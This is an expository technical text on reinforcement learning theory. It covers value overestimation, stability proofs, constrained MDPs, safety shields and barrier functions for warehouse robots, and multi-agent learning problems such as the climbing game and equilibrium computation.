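Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, all with a true value of zero. Its estimate for each action is correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, and bootstrapping passes this excess back to earlier states. If errors of the same size persisted at every step, with γ = 0.99, the overestimates would build up to about 152. Learning normally averages away some of the noise, so this example illustrates how errors can compound but doesn't predict their size in practice.

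Double estimators use two sets of estimates, A to choose the action and B to supply its value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, an action chosen because its estimate in A was too high is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in B. In the ten-action example, the average error falls from 1.54 to zero.

The double estimate can still be biased. If two actions have true values of 1 and 0 and the same unit noise, the ordinary maximum averages about 1.20, which is too high. Set A picks the worse action about 24% of the time, so the double estimate averages about 0.76, which is too low. Designers often prefer underestimates because an agent seeks out overestimated actions and then trains on their inflated values.

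Double DQN uses its current network to choose the action and the target network to estimate that action's value. The target network is an older copy of the current one, so their errors are not independent and some overestimation can remain. To separate the benefit of reducing overestimation from that of a more stable target, van Hasselt and colleagues reversed the roles, so the old copy chose the action and the current network estimated its value. Impossible value estimates appeared in 33% of those runs, compared with 61% for plain Q-learning. They were even less common in methods that took the value from the target network, so both overestimation and the moving target contribute to instability.

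### The theoretical case for normalisation

The case for treating these failures as optimisation faults draws on the two techniques that together stabilise Baird's example. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) shifts and rescales a network layer's outputs for each input so that their overall size stays within a fixed range. L2 regularisation continually pulls the weights towards zero.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows et al., 2024) proves why this can work. Learning is stable if a small move of the weights in any direction changes the average update in a way that pushes back against the move. The two-state example does not meet this condition, because raising w by 1 changes the update by 2γ − 1 = +0.98, which pushes w further away.

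For a deep network, the test splits into two parts. The off-policy part is the average of γab − b², where a is how strongly the weights affect the next state's estimate and b is how strongly they affect the current state's. In the two-state example, it is 0.99 × 2 × 1 − 1 = 0.98. On-policy data make this part negative by keeping the average of a² from exceeding that of b², but off-policy data don't impose that limit.

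For any value of b, γab − b² is at most γ²a²/4. LayerNorm caps the size of the features that feed the final layer, however large the earlier weights become. If the output function has a slope of at most 1, this limits a to 1 for a unit change in the final weights, so the off-policy part is at most about 0.245 at γ = 0.99. L2 regularisation slightly stronger than that cancels what remains. The other part of the test comes from the network's curvature and shrinks towards zero as the normalised layer gets wider.

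The theorem states that there is some finite width above which every network of this form passes the test, and therefore converges. It rests on several assumptions:

- States, actions and rewards have fixed limits, and the weights stay within a bounded region.
- The activation functions are smooth, which excludes the popular ReLU because of its kink at zero.
- The data are independent samples covering every state and action, or come from a process that settles quickly into a steady pattern.
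- The learning rate falls over time, slowly enough that its sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite.
- The update includes a small L2 pull on the earlier weights as well as the stronger pull on the final layer.

The proof gives no value for the required width, so an engineer can't check whether a particular network is wide enough. It also doesn't show that the final estimates are accurate. Gallici and colleagues note that learning can converge and still leave an error, and that strong L2 regularisation pulls the estimates towards zero, so they advise using it sparingly.

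A larger gap is that the proof covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy. Q-learning's target contains a maximum, so the policy it evaluates changes whenever the estimates do. PQN, the algorithm Gallici and colleagues built on their analysis, uses that maximum and has neither a target network nor a large replay buffer. Their comparison of methods lists PQN as convergent, and DQN and PPO as not convergent. The theorem supports the design of PQN but does not prove that the whole algorithm converges.

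The PQN analysis also contradicts an earlier claim by Yue and colleagues that LayerNorm alone is enough for stability, because it leaves a positive remainder that LayerNorm can't always remove. In a test on Baird's example, LayerNorm accounted for most of the improvement and L2 made little difference alone, but stability needed both. LayerNorm without L2 was enough in all the other tests, where PQN was competitive with PPO and several older methods. CrossQ, a variant of SAC, also drops target networks but uses a different normalisation technique, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

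This supports Klein and colleagues' practical advice more than the idea that the triad was only an optimisation fault. The two-state example diverges even though it has one weight, no noise and no curvature. The distinction may hardly matter to an engineer who can add LayerNorm and L2 in a few lines of code, as long as they don't treat the theorem as a guarantee about a particular robot.

### Bounds that theory still lacks

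More recent proofs also have gaps. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (October 2026) proves that two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width converge exponentially if they approach a fixed target faster than their own updates would move it. The result extends to an off-policy form of Q-learning with an entropy bonus like SAC's. But it assumes continuous time and exact averages over the data, whereas real training takes discrete steps on small random batches.

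*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a guarantee on how much data linear Q-learning needs when it uses a target network and caps the estimates. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples, until the error reaches a minimum set by what the linear model can represent. Deep Q-learning as engineers use it has no comparable bound. An operator can't calculate how far old logs may differ from the new policy before training becomes unstable.

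There is even less theory about plasticity loss. Klein and colleagues define it as the difference in error on the latest task between a network already trained on all the earlier tasks and one that starts with fresh random weights. If the first network ends with an error of 0.30 and the second with 0.20, the plasticity loss is 0.10. This measures the loss after it has happened. A predictive bound would give the largest possible loss as a function of how much the data had shifted, the number of updates and the size of the network.

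The first of those quantities still has no agreed measure. Klein and colleagues report a proof that linear models and a restricted class of deep linear networks avoid plasticity loss, but there is still no bound for nonlinear networks, where one is needed. Without it, a warehouse operator who changes the layout every year can't work out in advance when a network will stop adapting. The operator can, however, periodically train a fresh network on the new layout and see whether it overtakes the old one.

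## Theory of safety: what can be guaranteed

A robot can be trained stably and still be unsafe, because its policy may exceed a safety limit to earn more reward. All safety guarantees depend on something the designers already know. Some hold only on average, others hold at every step, and some apply only after training has finished.

### Putting a price on violations

A CMDP adds a cost function c(s, a) and a budget d to the ordinary decision problem. If J(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected discounted cost, the task is to

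maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

When a problem has several limits, each has its own cost function and budget. If the problem is small and the designers know all the transition probabilities, they can solve it exactly as a linear programme. The unknowns are how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies.

Most practical problems are too large for this, so programmers turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian is

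L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [J_c(π) − d]

where the multiplier λ is zero or positive. For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, which PPO or SAC can handle. After each round, the program raises λ if the policy went over budget and lowers it if the policy stayed under.

This approach relies on strong duality. For each multiplier λ, there is a highest value that any policy can give the Lagrangian. Strong duality holds if the lowest of these values, across all λ, equals the best reward achievable within the limits. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that it holds when rewards and costs are bounded, some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), and all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random. The proof uses the fact that any weighted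 average of two policies' visit frequencies can be produced by a single policy.

Strong duality nearly holds for neural networks flexible enough to imitate any policy closely. But a small error in the action probabilities can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ) in the visit frequencies, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

Strong duality can fail when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with only two states and two actions. The designers know one transition probability only to within a range, and they want the reward and the limit to hold up in the worst case. The best achievable reward is strictly below the value of the dual problem, which replaces the limit with a weighted penalty. Ma and colleagues note that methods that adjust the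 penalty's weight might still converge on such problems, but that the usual argument for trusting them no longer applies.

### The 30% example

A robot must choose once between two actions. Action A, a shortcut past a packer, has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Action B, the long way round, has a reward and a cost of 0. The budget for expected cost is 0.3. If the robot picks A with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the best policy within the budget picks A with probability 0.3.

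The Lagrangian is

p − λ(p − 0.3) = p(1 − λ) + 0.3λ

The best policy always chooses A when λ is below 1 and always chooses B when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, p drops out and all policies tie. The maximum of the Lagrangian is 1 − 0.7λ below λ = 1 and 0.3λ above it, so its lowest value is 0.3. Strong duality holds because this is also the best reward the constraint allows. Setting λ = 1 therefore gives the correct reward but doesn't determine which policy the learner should use.

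A learner that always takes the best action for the current λ will keep switching between A and B. Suppose λ starts at zero and changes each round by 0.1 times the cost minus the budget. A round with A raises λ by 0.07, and a round with B lowers it by 0.03. The learner plays A for the first 15 rounds, until λ passes 1, and then switches back and forth. In the long run it plays A in three rounds out of ten, so the average cost meets the budget. But an engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets a robot that either always takes the shortcut or never does.

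Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, described a similar problem where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places. No fixed weighting of the rewards singles out the best policy. A learner that changed its policy gradually also reacted late. In one run, a multiplier passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000, which prolonged the violation.

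Their remedy is to give the multiplier to the policy as an extra input and keep updating it after deployment, so that it tracks how far past behavior has exceeded the limits. They proved that the long-run average then meets every limit with probability one, provided that some policy meets the limits with a margin and that the measured rewards are bounded and unbiased. The robot still alternates between extremes, but in proportions that meet the limits on average.

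### What an average permits

If a cost of 1 stands for an injured packer, the optimal policy in this example injures someone in 30% of runs and still meets the limit exactly. Expected cost also does not depend on who is harmed, so a policy that endangers only the packers in aisle four can have the same expected cost as one that spreads the risk evenly. Discounting reduces the weight of later harm. Even at γ = 0.99, a collision 50 seconds ahead counts for only 0.7% of its full cost.

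Designers can set stricter kinds of limit. The table applies four kinds to actions A and B.

| Kind of limit | Example | How often the best policy picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average cost of at most 0.3 | 30% |
| Chance constraint | A cost of 1 or more in at most 5% of runs | 5% |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Average cost of at most 0.3 over the worst 10% of runs | 3% |
| Every-step constraint | No cost at any step | Never |

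Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR takes account of how bad a violation is. Suppose one robot has a cost of 0.3 on every shift, and another has no cost on 99 shifts and a cost of 30 on the hundredth. Both average 0.3 per shift and satisfy the chance constraint in the table. Over the worst 10% of shifts, however, the first robot averages 0.3 and the second 3, so only the first meets the CVaR limit.

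The stricter limits are harder to work with. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that CVaR limits often don't fit the linear structure of a CMDP and need specialised algorithms. Programmers usually enforce every-step limits with a separate component that corrects the learner's actions.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Penalising violations with a Lagrange multiplier can let a robot far exceed its cost limit while the multiplier adjusts. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit or close to it. CPO uses data from the current policy to estimate how a change would affect reward and cost. It then searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit and whose action probabilities stay close to the current ones. If the result appears to break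 the limit, CPO makes a smaller change to the policy.

The guarantee, as Kushwaha and colleagues set it out, is

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest permitted change in the policy, measured as an average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost in any state. The bound assumes that the current policy is within budget and that the cost estimates are exact.

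With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted overshoot is 140. But if the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy's total discounted cost can exceed 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing at these settings. Reducing the overshoot to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make learning extremely slow.

This is a worst-case bound, and actual overshoots may be far smaller. Even so, Kushwaha and colleagues go too far when they describe CPO as "keeping training safe". CPO is a sensible way to limit damage during training, but its theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular robot will stay within its safety limit.

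### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Control engineers have long proved closed-loop stability with a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number, rather like stored energy, that must not rise as the system runs. Chow and colleagues adapted the idea to CMDPs in 2018. In their version, the number L(s) is an upper limit on the cost still to come from state s. The designers start with a baseline policy that they know is safe and calculate L from its expected future cost. A new policy is acceptable if, in every state,

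expected immediate cost + γ × expected L(next state) ≤ L(s)

Suppose L(s) is 0.30 and the possible next states have an average L of 0.25. A turn with an immediate cost of 0.05 is acceptable because its total is 0.2975, but a faster turn with an immediate cost of 0.10 exceeds L(s) with a total of 0.3475. If every state passes this test, applying the inequality repeatedly shows that the total expected cost from the start is at most L(start), which the designers have set within the budget.

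This is still a limit on expected cost, so it permits individual harms. In practice, a neural network estimates L, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

A control barrier function is used to enforce limits that must hold at every step. Designers choose a function h(s) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Before each action, the program checks that h won't fall too quickly, for example by more than 20% in one step. A value of 1 could then drop to 0.8 and 0.64, but never below zero. If the agent proposes an action that fails the check, the program substitutes the nearest one that passes.

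The hard part is finding an h for which some action always passes. The free distance minus the braking distance is a better choice than the free distance alone, because a fast robot may be unable to stop in time. A robot that travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop, so with 3 metres free, h is 1 metre. But if a wet floor halves its deceleration, it needs 4 metres and will hit the obstacle, although the calculated h was positive. Barrier functions guarantee safety at every step only if the model of the robot's motion is right or the designers have allowed for the model's largest possible error.

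### How to build a shield

A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. Engineers can compute a shield by treating the task as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment picks the worst possible result. They mark every state that breaks the limit, then mark every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat until no new marks appear. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are unmarked.

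Suppose a robot moves a whole number of floor cells per step and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. If it is moving at speed 2 with no free cells ahead, it must move at least one cell and will crash, so the first pass marks that state. At speed 3 with two free cells ahead, the robot moves two cells even if it brakes as hard as it can. That puts it in the state already marked, so the second pass marks this one too. With three free cells, it can stop in time, and the shield allows it to brake.

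Speed limits are harder to build in than forbidden places because speed depends on more than one position. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) extended the game to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They proved that a shield must store exactly one past state for a speed limit, two for acceleration and three for jerk. On a track with 100 positions, an acceleration limit involves about 10,000 two-state histories and a jerk limit about a million three-state ones. Solving for the speed limit first removes many of these histories before the program checks acceleration.

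A shield can protect people starting at the first training step, whatever the agent's policy. But the agent never experiences the situations that the shield blocks.

### Shields that allow some risk

A zero-risk shield blocks every action that has any chance of eventually leading to harm. In an occupied building, that may leave a robot with almost no permitted actions. An operator might prefer to allow, say, a 5% chance of a minor bump per shift.

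In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of a safety violation, there are problems in which no shield can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy unchanged. With a limit of zero, a shield can do both.

The proof needs only a few states. Suppose the robot is equally likely to arrive at junction 1 or junction 2, each junction has a safe exit and one that always causes a crash, and the limit is a 50% chance of a crash. A policy that takes the dangerous exit at only one junction meets the limit, but a policy that takes it at both always crashes. When the robot chooses the dangerous exit at junction 1, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done at junction 2. If the shield allows the dangerous exit at both junctions, it isn't safe, and if it blocks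 that exit at either junction, it interferes with a safe policy.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield calculates as if the robot would have acted as safely as possible wherever it didn't go, so it never blocks a safe policy but can let an unsafe one through. A pessimistic shield uses the worst possible behaviour instead, so it is safe but blocks too much. A saturated shield fixes in advance what it allows, for example the dangerous exit at junction 1 but never at junction 2. It is safe, and making it any more permissive would make it unsafe.

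They also built shields step by step from logs of an agent's choices, adding each choice only if the whole shield stayed safe. In a simulated drone delivery task, an agent trained only for reward had a 24% probability of crashing. With the crash probability limited to 20%, a zero-risk shield allowed 21% of the agent's actions, while the shield built from logs allowed 66% and kept the crash probability at 20%. An older kind of shield, which judges each action separately, allowed every action, leaving the crash probability at 24%.

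The new shields answered at least 700 queries a second in the main tests, far more than a robot making ten decisions a second needs. But the calculation requires exact transition probabilities, which a warehouse operator won't have.

### Shields built from data

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact probabilities with ranges estimated from samples. The shield must keep the risk within the limit for every probability in these ranges. The ranges contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, and when they do, every policy the shield allows is safe.

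They also proved that the shield can match the reward of any policy that is safe across those ranges, exactly or approximately depending on the precision of the calculation. The impossibility result doesn't rule this out, probably because their agent has to declare how it will divide its remaining risk among the possible next states, which gives the shield the information that was missing. At the two junctions, the agent could assign a risk of 1 to junction 1 and 0 to junction 2, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

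In three simulated environments, agents with shields built from single best estimates earned high rewards but often broke the limit when data were scarce. Agents with shields built from ranges stayed within the limit but earned less reward until they had more data. With very few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that the program couldn't build a shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to establish a low failure rate, so the evidence for safety is mainly the proof.

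Data alone can't show that an event is impossible. If a robot takes an action 20,000 times in some state without skidding, the chance of a skid could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that repeated the action ten times a second would skid about once every 11 minutes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designers know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability any possible transition can have.

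### Why nobody can promise zero violations from nothing

Suppose a robot has two identical-looking buttons that it has never pressed, and one is fatal. In one possible world it is the left button, and in another it is the right. The robot has observed the same things in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both until it presses a button. If it presses the left button first with probability q, its first press is fatal with probability q in the first world and 1 − q in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. A larger network or a longer calculation can't help, because the data don't show which button is fatal.

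The robot could press neither button, but only if it already knows that waiting is safe. That is prior knowledge, and if the robot always waits, it never learns what the harmless button does. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws the same general conclusion, that no policy can be certified as safe without some assumption about how the environment works.

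The impossibility applies to limits that allow no mistakes at all, which are the limits people usually have in mind when they call a machine safe. Learning may still be possible under a positive budget. If a mistake does little harm and the robot survives it, the robot can identify the dangerous button by pressing it once.

### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

The simplest useful knowledge is a safe fallback policy, such as braking to a stop. A supervisor program lets the agent explore while the fallback can still bring it to safety, and switches to the fallback before it no longer can. This requires knowing where the fallback works. Braking is a good fallback on a level floor, but not on a ramp or where a stationary robot would block a fire exit. The supervisor also limits performance, because the agent can never try anything from which the fallback couldn't recover, even if it would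 have turned out well.

If safety varies smoothly with a robot's actions, testing one action can show that similar ones are safe. Suppose the robot has cornered at 1 m/s with 0.6 metres to spare, and the engineers know that each extra 1 m/s uses up at most 2 metres of that margin. Speeds up to 1.3 m/s must then be safe. The robot can try 1.2 m/s, measure the new margin and repeat. Because it proceeds in small steps, it can't reach a safe higher speed if the speeds in between are dangerous. The guarantee also fails if the engineers have underestimated how quickly the margin shrinks. This method doesn't work for the two buttons, because they allow no intermediate action.

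A model with error bounds can support larger steps. The method by Vignola and colleagues starts with a rough model of the robot's motion, a known limit on the model's error, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that limit. It samples many possible models and accepts a new policy only if the policy's expected cost stays below a tightened budget in all of them. As data accumulate, the sampled models differ less, so more policies qualify. With high probability, the true expected cost stays within the original budget in every training episode.

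This guarantee also limits performance, because the method finds a nearly optimal policy only among those it can reach from the starting policies by a continuous path of policies that are safe by some margin. The method tightens the budget by an amount that grows with the square of the episode length. For a robot with four state variables, 100 steps per episode, a maximum cost of 1 per step and random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula reduces the budget by 200,000 times the permitted modelling error. To keep the reduction to 1, at least one of the sampled models must match the real robot to within 0.000005 in every state variable. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of sampled models can be large and report that far fewer are enough in practice, although the proof doesn't cover the smaller number. The guarantee also applies only to the expected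 cost per episode, so it doesn't rule out individual collisions.

### When the agent cannot see the danger

All these methods become harder to apply when the safety limit concerns something the robot's sensors miss, such as a person around the end of an aisle. Whether the next step is safe depends on the true state, but the robot has to choose its action based only on its observations.

One approach is to maintain a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone is standing around the corner, and a sensor detects people 90% of the time with no false alarms. After one reading that detects nobody, the chance falls to about 0.2%. If sensor errors were independent, a few more readings would make it negligible. But if a shelf blocks the sensor's view, every reading fails for the same reason and the chance stays at 2%. A robot that treated the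 readings as independent would wrongly lower its estimate after each one.

A zero-risk shield can track the set of possible states instead of their probabilities, and block any action that could lead from any of those states to harm. Ma and colleagues cite 2023 work by Carr and colleagues on shields that guarantee safety in this strict sense under partial observability. Such a shield requires knowledge of which states can produce which observations. If the sensor might have missed a person in the aisle, states with a person there stay in the set, however unlikely they are, and the robot can't enter until an observation rules them out.

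In practice, designers often replace the hidden limit with a stricter one on things the robot can measure. If the robot can brake at 1 m/s² and sees 2 metres of clear floor, it can travel at up to 2 m/s and still stop within that distance, ignoring reaction time. If it sees only half a metre, the limit is 1 m/s. The robot therefore slows down at every blind corner, even though there is often nobody behind it. Even this rule assumes that nobody steps into space the robot has already judged to be clear.

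Unrecorded harm also distorts training, because a multiplier responds only to the harm that the program records. If the sensors record one near miss in three, a policy that appears to cause the permitted 0.3 near misses per shift really causes 0.9. Training does not correct this excess, and it may even steer the policy toward the places where the sensors record least.

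## Theory of several learners: moving targets, credit and equilibrium

The guarantees for a single learner assume that its environment follows fixed rules, even if the designers don't know them, and a second learner breaks that assumption. The agents also choose their actions separately, which makes it harder for them to cooperate well and stay within joint safety limits than it would be for one controller moving every robot.

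### From a decision problem to a game

A Markov game extends the MDP to several agents. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). The next state depends on the current state and the joint action, the list of all the agents' actions. If all the agents have the same reward function, the game is cooperative. If there are two agents and their rewards always add up to zero, it is purely competitive. Traffic with cars from different manufacturers falls somewhere in between.

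In the basic game every agent sees the whole state, which warehouse robots cannot do. The partially observed cooperative form, usually called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), gives each agent its own observations and all agents a single shared reward. Each robot must choose its action from its own history of observations. Huh and Mohapatra point out that even the agents' combined histories may not reveal the state. For example, if no robot can see the far end of aisle four, pooling their camera images won't show a person standing there.

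### Why each robot's world keeps changing

The game's transition function is fixed, but a single robot doesn't face that function. It faces an average over what the others might do:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over the other agents' possible actions a₋ᵢ, and π₋ᵢ is the probability that their policies choose a₋ᵢ. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) builds its analysis on this average. When the other agents learn, π₋ᵢ changes, which changes Pᵢ.

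Suppose robot 1 gets a clear run through an aisle unless robot 2 enters at the same time. If robot 2 enters 10% of the time, robot 1's chance of a clear run is 90%. If robot 2 then learns to enter 80% of the time, the chance falls to 20%, although the floor and the motors haven't changed. A replay buffer with equal amounts of data from the two periods would give an estimate of 55%, which is wrong for both.

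Adding the other robots' actions to the input removes this problem, since P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) does not depend on anyone's policy. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. Ten robots with 5 actions each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, joint actions, compared with 50 individual ones. At ten decisions a second, trying each joint action once in a single state would take more than 11 days.

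### The climbing game

Independent learners can fail even when they share a reward and there is only one state. Claus and Boutilier showed this in 1998 with the climbing game, in which two agents each choose A, B or C and both receive the number in the table.

| | Robot 2 plays A | Robot 2 plays B | Robot 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Robot 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
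| Robot 1 plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Early in training, both robots act more or less at random. Against a random partner, robot 1 averages −6.33 with A, −5.67 with B and 1.67 with C. Robot 2 averages −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67 for the same actions. Each robot therefore learns to prefer C and to avoid the action needed for the best outcome, 11, because that action usually gives a poor result.

The robots don't necessarily stay at C. If both play C, robot 1 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to B, and robot 2 can then raise it to 7 by switching too. They stop there because either robot would lower the reward by changing its choice alone. Both playing B is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Both playing A is another, as *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective* (2019) notes, and it gives both robots a higher reward.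 But if robot 2 divides its other choices evenly between B and C, it must already play A more than 61% of the time before A becomes robot 1's best choice.

*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this relative overgeneralisation and extends the game to n agents. The team earns n if everyone picks the first of three actions, nothing if only some do, and n/2 if nobody does. When twelve agents explore at random, each of the other two actions earns 1,024 times as much on average as the first, even though the team would earn twice as much if everyone picked the first than if nobody did.

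The climbing game is still used as a test. *QSIM* (2026) includes a version and observes that many algorithms settle for safer outcomes. One remedy is optimism, which gives less weight to results worse than expected, on the assumption that a partner's exploration caused them. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), learners with optimistic updates reached the best outcome, while the same algorithm without them stopped at a local optimum. The assumption is risky outside such games. If a wet floor caused the −30, an optimistic robot would give too little weight to a real hazard.

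### Working out who earned the reward

A shared reward doesn't show which agent earned it. If robot 1 delivers a shelf while robot 2 spins on the spot, both receive 1 point, and a simple policy-gradient method makes robot 2 more likely to spin again. This is the multi-agent form of credit assignment, the problem of working out which action or agent caused a reward or a cost.

Most remedies use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents share information while training but each acts on its own observations afterwards. During training, a centralised critic can estimate Q(s, a) for the joint action. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, use such a critic to compare what a robot did with what it might have done:

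Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | s) Q(s, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum averages over robot i's own possible actions while the others' actions stay fixed. In the delivery example, the team would have earned 1 point whatever robot 2 did, so robot 2's advantage is 1 − 1 = 0 and its spinning gets no credit. If robot 1 was equally likely to deliver or to idle, its advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

This doesn't help with the climbing game. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses that game to show that a centralised critic and separate critics give the same policy gradient in expectation. The centralised critic correctly values A with A at 11, but robot 1's update still averages over robot 2's current behaviour, so A again averages −6.33. COMA's baseline also leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the action robot 1 actually took. The baseline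 removes noise, which matters a great deal with twelve robots, but it doesn't move the learners to a different equilibrium.

### Value decomposition and its limits

Value decomposition builds the team's value from one value per agent. The simplest version adds them up. QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines them with a mixing network whose output never falls when an agent's own value rises:

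∂Q_total / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

This property, called monotonicity, ensures that the team's best joint action consists of each agent's own best action. Ten robots with 5 actions each can therefore find the best joint action with 50 evaluations instead of 9,765,625, and each robot needs only its own observations to choose its part.

Monotonicity also rules out many games. It requires that if robot 1 ranks one action above another, the ranking holds whatever robot 2 does. In the climbing game, A is better than B for robot 1 if robot 2 plays A (11 against −30), and worse if robot 2 plays B (−30 against 7). No monotonic mixture can produce both rankings, however large the network. The same is true when two robots meet at a junction and exactly one should go, which is a common problem in warehouses. QMIX can learn that the robot on the left goes first, because the mixing weights may change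 with the state, but it can't represent a choice that depends on what the other robot is choosing at the same instant.

The errors can be large. If a program fits a sum of individual values to the climbing game by least squares, with all nine joint actions sampled equally often, it estimates the value of the best joint action at −9.2 instead of 11, and the value of both robots playing C at 8.8 instead of 5. Both robots would then choose C.

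A network with a separate output for every joint action can represent any of these games, but it may take too long to train. In the many-agent climb game, *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that such a network did not learn the correct values in the time allowed, while all the factored designs at least ranked the suboptimal actions correctly. For a large team, an engineer therefore has to choose between a factored model that is too simple for some tasks and a joint model that needs more data than the team can supply.

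### Competing learners can go in circles

When agents compete, learning may never settle. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 point if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and player 2's result is the opposite. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time.

Let x be player 1's probability of heads minus one half, and y the same for player 2. Player 1's expected score is 4xy. If both follow their own gradients with learning rate η, each round changes the values to

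x ← x + 4ηy and y ← y − 4ηx

Player 1 moves towards the side player 2 favours, while player 2 moves away from the side player 1 favours. Each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², by 1 + 16η², so the players spiral outwards for any positive learning rate. At η = 0.05, the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.5 in about 82 rounds, by which point a player can be showing the same side almost every time. With infinitely small steps, the players would circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance.

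Over one of those perfect circles, each player's average probability of playing heads is exactly one half. As with the robot and the shortcut past a packer, the average behaviour is right but the latest policy never is, and here an opponent could easily exploit that policy.

### Why equilibria are hard to compute

Better algorithms can find the equilibrium in matching pennies, since two-player games with opposite rewards are comparatively easy. General games are harder, as two results summarised below show. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) reports that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two players in a one-shot game. This makes it at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have solutions but have no known efficient general method for finding them. The paper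 also reports that the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium in a Markov game can grow exponentially with the number of players. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that the problem in any particular warehouse is intractable.

Correlated equilibria are easier to find. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. Suppose two robots meet at a junction. Crossing alone is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and a crash is worth −10 to each robot. A traffic light that picks one of them at random to cross gives each an average of 0.5 with no crashes. If the other robot obeys the light, disobeying only lowers a robot's payoff, because waiting at green gives up the 1 and crossing at red causes a crash. Without the light, the only equilibrium in which both robots use the same strategy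 has each crossing with probability 1/11. Each then averages 0, and they crash about once in 121 meetings.

A correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium because its unknowns are the probabilities of joint actions, and the condition that no player gains by disobeying the mediator is linear in them. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently, so each joint probability must be a product of individual ones, which makes the problem nonlinear. Simple learning rules also reach correlated equilibria and a weaker version, coarse correlated equilibria, in which a player must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation. The overall record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player could have done noticeably better on average with a single fixed action.

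In practice, someone has to provide the signal. A warehouse operator can install the equivalent of a traffic light, but rival carmakers would have to agree on one for their cars on an open road.

### The curse of multiagency

The data an algorithm needs can grow with the number of joint actions, a problem called the curse of multiagency. Researchers have largely avoided it in ordinary Markov games, where several algorithms learn coarse correlated equilibria from a number of samples that depends on the size of the largest individual action set. In the example of ten robots, that size is 5, compared with 9,765,625 joint actions.

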